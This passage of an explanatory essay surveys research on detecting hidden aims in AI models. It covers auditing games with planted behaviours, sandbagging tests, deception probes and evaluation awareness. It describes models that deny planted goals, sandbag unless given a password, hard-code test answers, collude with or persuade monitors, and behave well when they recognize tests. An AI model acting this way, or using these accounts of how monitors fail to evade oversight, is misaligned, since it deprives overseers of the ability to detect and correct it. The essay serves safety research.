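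For more capable models, written reasoning probably only postpones the need for interpretability. The jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes suggests that the range of tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning is growing quickly. A deceptive model may also need to write very little to get through training. It only has to do its work well, and Hubinger pointed out that it needn't think about deception while doing so. Months of innocent reasoning are therefore weak evidence about what it would do given a real opportunity.

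Schulz's safety case has a more specific gap. Its first step tests what the model can do without writing, and if the model underperforms, the step would look sound when it isn't. Schulz lists deliberate underperformance as one reason the test might miss an ability, and OpenAI's results suggest that a model like Astra could underperform unnoticed. The developer therefore needs some assurance that the model is really trying. Buhl and colleagues lacked the same assurance for debate and expected white-box techniques to provide it.

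OpenAI says it won't accept further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to new situations. It is looking at monitors that read activations and at "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehavior. Auditors have begun to compare activation monitors with black-box methods. Confessions also have to be trained, so training could again produce a reporter that says what people would believe instead of what the model knows.

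## Experiments that compare inside and outside methods

If written reasoning becomes a poorer record of what models do, as OpenAI found with GPT-6 Astra, developers need to know how much they could learn from activations instead. To test this, researchers need a model whose hidden aim they already know, so they train one to follow some goal or habit and to deny it. They then give the model to auditors who don't know the secret, and vary what the auditors may use. They call this kind of model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists study in place of people.

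### Auditors looking for a planted aim

Anthropic ran an early game of this kind in 2025. Samuel Marks, Hubinger and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, then trained it to conceal that objective from hostile questioners. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The team that failed had only black-box access, according to *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), an essay by the deception team at the research organization FAR.AI.

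That result is what you would expect from Hubinger's 2020 remark, but it comes from a single game. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be this one. Nobody can rerun the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can start afresh as often as needed. They planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One version of the model subtly favors Russia's interests when discussing policy, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and a third invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety. They planted each behavior in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on 40,000 made-up documents that describe it. They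 then used two methods to train the models not to confess, the stricter of which explicitly penalized confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behavior and training methods.

The agent could always converse with the model, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behavior. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool.

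| What the agent had besides conversation | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The model writing the user's side of a conversation, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| The first words of the model's answer, chosen for it, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
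| Records from an automated auditor called Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is another model that writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the agent used the same techniques poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it.

Five of the tools used activations: the push towards honesty, a push towards confession, a sparse autoencoder that listed active features, a "logit lens" that shows which words the network favors partway through its layers, and an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. They made almost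 no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stricter training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Averaged over all four groups, the five tools changed the success rate by less than half a point. The push towards honesty was much of the reason, because models under it often admitted to faults they didn't have and sent the agent after false leads. Without it, the other four tools raised the success rate by about three points on average, a real gain but a small one next to the 22 points from the best black-box tool.

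The agent found a hidden skepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone. With the sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of governments, asked about AI policy, and found the skepticism in 8 runs. With the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. But when that model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

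The agent accounts for some of the shortfall. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. Its features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, which are closely related to the hidden behavior, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have made the connection, so the results of the comparison depend on the agent as well as the tools.

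Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had found a similar ranking with simpler secrets. One of their models gives hints about a word it must never say, another obeys an extra instruction given in encoded form, and a third answers as if it knew the user's sex while denying that it knows. They used a smaller model as the auditor to imitate people overseeing something more capable than themselves, and it usually had to guess the secret from a single exchange.

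The auditor succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with the second and third models when it wrote the start of the model's answer, with words such as "My secret is:", or had the model write the user's next message. White-box tools also helped with these models, but less. For the secret word, no method worked well until the researchers combined the opening words with a request for the word in another language.

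Cywiński and colleagues explain why the white-box tools lagged when the auditor asked for the secret outright. A model can refuse such a question without using the secret, so its activations during the refusal may contain no trace of it. This is a small example of Hubinger's point that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about deception while it is being inspected.

The way researchers plant a secret can also favor one kind of tool. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their models on small sets of examples that all related to the secret. The models' activations then always leaned towards the secret, which made the white-box tools look unrealistically good. They fixed this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations. In AuditBench, the bias favored black-box tools. The best of these, raw text continuation, succeeded 86.6 and 82.6 percent of the time on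 models trained on documents, a form of training it closely resembles. Its gains were modest on models trained on conversations, and largely disappeared when those models also had the stricter training against confession. In that hardest group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

The black-box methods did better in these experiments, but mostly on models that were not very good at keeping secrets. Both kinds of tool added little on the models that kept secrets best.

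### Models that hide what they can do

The UK AI Security Institute tested a different kind of concealment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*: sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging.

Two of the five models were trained to underperform. The red team had trained a model with 70 billion parameters to imitate the answers of one with 8 billion unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and its password was easy to overlook. It performed at full ability if the description of its tools had a two-space indent, and underperformed if it had the usual four. The other three models were honest, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as piling up double negatives or switching between Greek, Chinese and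 Arabic. The last was a copy of the small model, padded with layers that do nothing.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try prompts and use deception probes, which are classifiers that read activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly, catching Oak. It wrongly accused all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other dishonest model. Cedar's mistakes looked like a weaker model's because it had learned them from one.

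The probes had pointed to Cedar, whose deception scores were high on many of the tests and more consistently high than any other model's. But the blue team had some reason not to rely on the probes. They also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, which the red team had planned, and they scored Oak no higher for deception when it was holding back than when it had its password. Following the probes would have improved the blue team's predictions somewhat.

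In the second phase, the blue team could also train the models. It trained a model on a single correct worked answer to a test question and checked how much the model's score on the whole test rose. Cedar's scores jumped, and the blue team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 percent. The team ran out of time before trying the method on the hacking challenges. It lost confidence in its correct verdict on Oak and finished with two of five verdicts right. Later analysis showed that training on one worked answer would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by about 35 points. The method also produces false alarms, since one honest model improved by 10 points on difficult science questions.

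The most useful method in the game is hard to classify. It requires changing the model's weights, which Casper and colleagues count as white-box access, but the blue team relied on a test score and learned nothing from the network's internals. The method also needs a correct answer to train on, so it doesn't carry over to finding out a model's goals.

The rules favored the probes because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box detection but not white-box detectors. The institute wanted to imitate a developer who keeps white-box tools out of training. Its researchers also caution that one blue team and ten models, five of them from an easier trial game, are too few to estimate how often any method works.

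Unlike Anthropic's earlier game, this one included innocent models, and three of the four wrong verdicts in the first phase were false accusations against them. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so a tool that turns up something suspicious in every model is of little use.

### Probes for deception

To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations on two kinds of examples, such as honest and dishonest statements, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. The blue team trained its probes on activations from a model playing an honest or dishonest character while making simple factual statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes built with a well-known version of this method do poorly across varied examples of deception, and argues that this variety makes a universal probe hard to build.

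FAR.AI's deception team had worked on the institute's game, and its essay of March 2026 argued that white-box methods were still more promising. Its first objection to black-box monitoring was that a monitor as capable as the model it watches may be untrustworthy, while a weaker one may be easy to fool. The team built an example of each problem. One model judged transcripts accurately, except that it always declared its own transcripts safe when they contained help with biological weapons. It recognized its own writing without any label. Another model cheated on programming problems and added an argument that persuaded a weaker monitor to accept the result, even after a warning to look out for that kind of cheating. A simple probe, by contrast, has no goals that the model could appeal to.

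The essay's main argument is that a strategically deceptive model must keep its story consistent, so it probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is concealing it. The essay grants that a probe may pick up the wrong representation or miss one that isn't in a form it can read, and that a monitor built from a language model may handle unfamiliar cases better because of its broad knowledge of the world. It is more optimistic about concealment than Hubinger was. It predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will hide things from a black-box monitor sooner than from a probe, because training pushes harder on outputs than on internal features and suppressing useful features tends to make a model less capable. This is little evidence about what happens when a developer trains directly against the probe. The institute's researchers kept their red team from doing this, partly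 because earlier work had shown that it can succeed.

Seven months later, colleagues at FAR.AI published the larger experiment the essay had called for. In *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), they trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, and the more elaborate probes read many layers and many words at once. The probes had to recognize when a model states something it believes is false, which is a narrower target than deception. In nearly all the training examples, the transcript itself revealed the truth, so the researchers could label them without knowing what any model believed.

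They tested the probes on agents doing office or programming work with tools, some of which also had instructions to carry out a secret side task. After each step, they asked the agent a question, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in the answer "No" and then "Yes", and compared the probe's output for each. On one set of tasks, the probe ranked a step of sabotage above an innocent step 98.7 percent of the time, against 97.7 percent for the strongest text monitor. On another set, the figures were 98.0 and 97.6 percent. The gap looks larger when one innocent step in a hundred is allowed to raise a false alarm. At that rate, the best probe on the largest Qwen model (a Chinese open-weight family) flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than the text monitor, and cost a fraction as much to run.

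The text monitors were given neither the agents' reasoning nor their system prompts, while the probes read activations computed from everything the agent had seen, including its instructions. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose this comparison because they expect written reasoning to become less reliable, but it doesn't show that probes beat a monitor that can read the reasoning. One false alarm per hundred steps would also be a burden in practice, since an agent that takes 10,000 innocent steps would set off about a hundred alarms.

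Their second test comes closest to the argument about an honest model and its deceptive twin. They used eight models with different planted goals, each trained to deny its own. Seven came from Cooney, Africa and Irving, who had found probes ineffective on them. Two of these models can give the same denial of a goal that only one of them has, so the text alone can't show which is lying. For one such pair, with the reasoning removed, the probe ranked the lie above the true denial 99.5 percent of the time. It scored above 90 percent on five of the eight models, and 81 and 83 percent on two that secretly assume the user's sex.

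Asking the model whether it had answered truthfully, then comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", worked about as well as probing its activations. The median score over the eight models was 91.3 percent for asking and 90.8 percent for the probe. Seeing those probabilities requires more access than reading the answer but much less than studying the network. The twins in this experiment gave the same answers but were not quite identical from the outside.

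The test also included only denials that a monitor had flagged after reading the model's reasoning. The researchers did this to be sure that the denials were lies, and they then hid the reasoning from the probe. The probe might have less to detect in a model that never puts its goal into words.

Two results suggest that the probe's performance depends heavily on what the model believes when questioned. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, and to behave normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94 percent of its denials to business customers but only 2 percent of the same denials to free users, with a false alarm rate of 2 percent in both cases. With free users, the model seems to act as a character without that goal, so its denial is in some sense sincere. Another model had learned to underperform in mathematics.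 The probe did little better than chance on its denials, at 63 percent, but reached 93 percent when the conversation contained an example of the behavior. Hollinsworth and colleagues conclude that the model probably didn't believe it had the goal until it saw the evidence.

An overseer trying to rule out scheming would have to worry about the same problem. If the model's aim becomes active only in certain circumstances, a probe won't detect it in others, and the model would pass for the same reason it would pass behavioral tests.

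### What planted aims can show

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the examples they would need to evaluate any deception detector. Testing one requires cases labeled as honest or deceptive, and the label depends on the model's beliefs and goals. All three work at Google DeepMind, and Nanda expressed doubts about interpretability in a reply to Amodei the same year.

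Smith and colleagues borrow a distinction from the study of animals. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs acts on a view of what the opponent believes. The model that overseers fear resembles the poker player, but a model trained to give wrong answers unless it sees a password may be closer to the dog. Smith and colleagues think this is likely true of some earlier password models built at the UK AI Security Institute.

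Many test scenarios are also ambiguous because the model may be playing a part. In one, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well, but it also described its upright posture and steady voice, as one would in a short story. The benchmark would count the reply as dishonest, but the model wasn't deceiving anyone if it took the prompt as a writing exercise.

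Researchers who plant a belief in a model still have to check whether the model holds it, using much the same methods as they would on any other model. Training on made-up documents sometimes fails to instill the intended belief, especially if the belief is implausible. If the researchers also train the model to hide the belief, they lose the simplest way to confirm that it is there.

This makes failures as hard to interpret as successes. If a probe misses a planted habit, the probe may be poor, or the habit may be a reflex that involves no concealment to detect. In the second case, the same probe might do better against a model that really schemes. Black-box methods face a similar uncertainty. The institute's red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it, and reading their reasoning couldn't have caught them. A real sandbagger that reasons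 about its strategy may be easier to detect, or harder if it adapts to the auditors.

Success at detecting planted behavior may not carry over to aims that models develop in other ways. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training that adds one narrow behavior changes a small part of a network and leaves readable traces. An aim that formed gradually over the whole of training might be spread more widely. In at least one partial exception to the reliance on planted behavior, Hollinsworth and colleagues also used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China were already known to answer falsely. Every probe scored 98 percent or higher on all but the smallest model. But the researchers counted only clear lies and clearly truthful answers, and they used a model from another country to identify both, so an outside monitor that knew the facts would also have worked.

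Experiments with planted aims are most useful for showing that a tool misses something fairly simple, or that it can find something real when nobody has told the auditor what to look for. They can't establish how likely a model is to be free of hidden aims after an audit finds none. Even if their detection rates carried over to aims that nobody planted, they would give limited reassurance. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and a search finds it 58 percent of the time, the best rate in AuditBench, with no false positives. A model that passes the search still has about a 4.5 percent chance of having a hidden aim. At the 22 percent average success rate for the hardest group in AuditBench, the chance is about 8 percent.

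### Models that recognize a test

Hubinger wanted to see inside models because a deceptive one will behave well whenever it thinks it is in training. The auditing games mostly don't test for this. Their models have a secret and deny it, but few of them decide how to behave by working out whether someone is testing them. Oak came closest, since it tended to hold back when it saw the usual indentation.

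Ordinary models show some ability to recognize tests. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether prompts from MASK, the benchmark that contains the Secret Service scenario, looked like prompts from real use. The larger, newer models mostly found them unconvincing and rated prompts from real applications as much more plausible. When asked what job a prompt's author probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer for MASK prompts, but seldom for real ones.

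These questions may overstate how often models recognize tests, because a model may not consider whether a scenario is real until someone asks. Unprompted mentions, which GPT-6 Astra made in about a tenth of OpenAI's coding tasks, understate it, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down. The true rate probably lies between the two.

Even a modest ability to recognize tests can make results misleading. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but misbehaves 5 percent of the time when it believes the situation is real. Testers would see misbehavior in 0.5 percent of cases, a tenth of the rate users would see.

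An overseer with access to activations can try to correct for this with the method that AuditBench used to push models towards honesty. Researchers record activations on prompts that the model takes for tests and on prompts that it takes for real use. They subtract the real-use average from the test average, then subtract that difference from the model's activations while it works through a test. In the example, if this worked perfectly, the measured rate of misbehavior would rise from 0.5 to 5 percent, and the testers would know that the first figure was too low. The goal is to make the model behave during tests as it would in real use, as in the 2025 paper *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* by Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda.

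This use of interpretability bears most directly on Hubinger's claim, because it addresses the reason he gave for distrusting behavior. The tools also have to do less than he required. The overseer has to find one representation, that of being in a test, and can then go back to watching what the model does, without having to find the model's goal, decide what deception looks like in a network, or prove that something is absent. The labels are also easier to get. Developers always know which prompts are tests and can ask the model which ones it takes to be tests, whereas Smith and colleagues complained that nobody can say for certain which examples are deceptive.

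The method can still go wrong. A push on the activations may change more than one belief, as in AuditBench's honesty experiment, where models confessed to faults they didn't have. If misbehavior rises after researchers suppress the signs of recognition, they need to check that an unrelated push of the same size doesn't have the same effect. If misbehavior doesn't rise, the model may be well behaved, or the researchers may have found the wrong representation or only part of it. A model waiting for a particular event, such as the publication of the factors of RSA-2048, would behave well even if it believed the situation was real.

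Smith and colleagues also suggest a black-box approach to the same problem, which is to measure whether a model behaves differently when testers make it more or less obvious that it is being tested. This requires no claims about what the model believes. Testers can also build tests from real conversations, to come closer to Santos-Grueiro's case of a model that can't tell tests from use. This will remain practical only as long as testers can make convincing scenarios faster than models learn to recognize them as tests. FAR.AI's essay argues that it would be very hard to gain high confidence in a model from tests alone, even if testers could be sure that the model didn't recognize them, because the tests would have to cover every dangerous situation that the model might meet in use.
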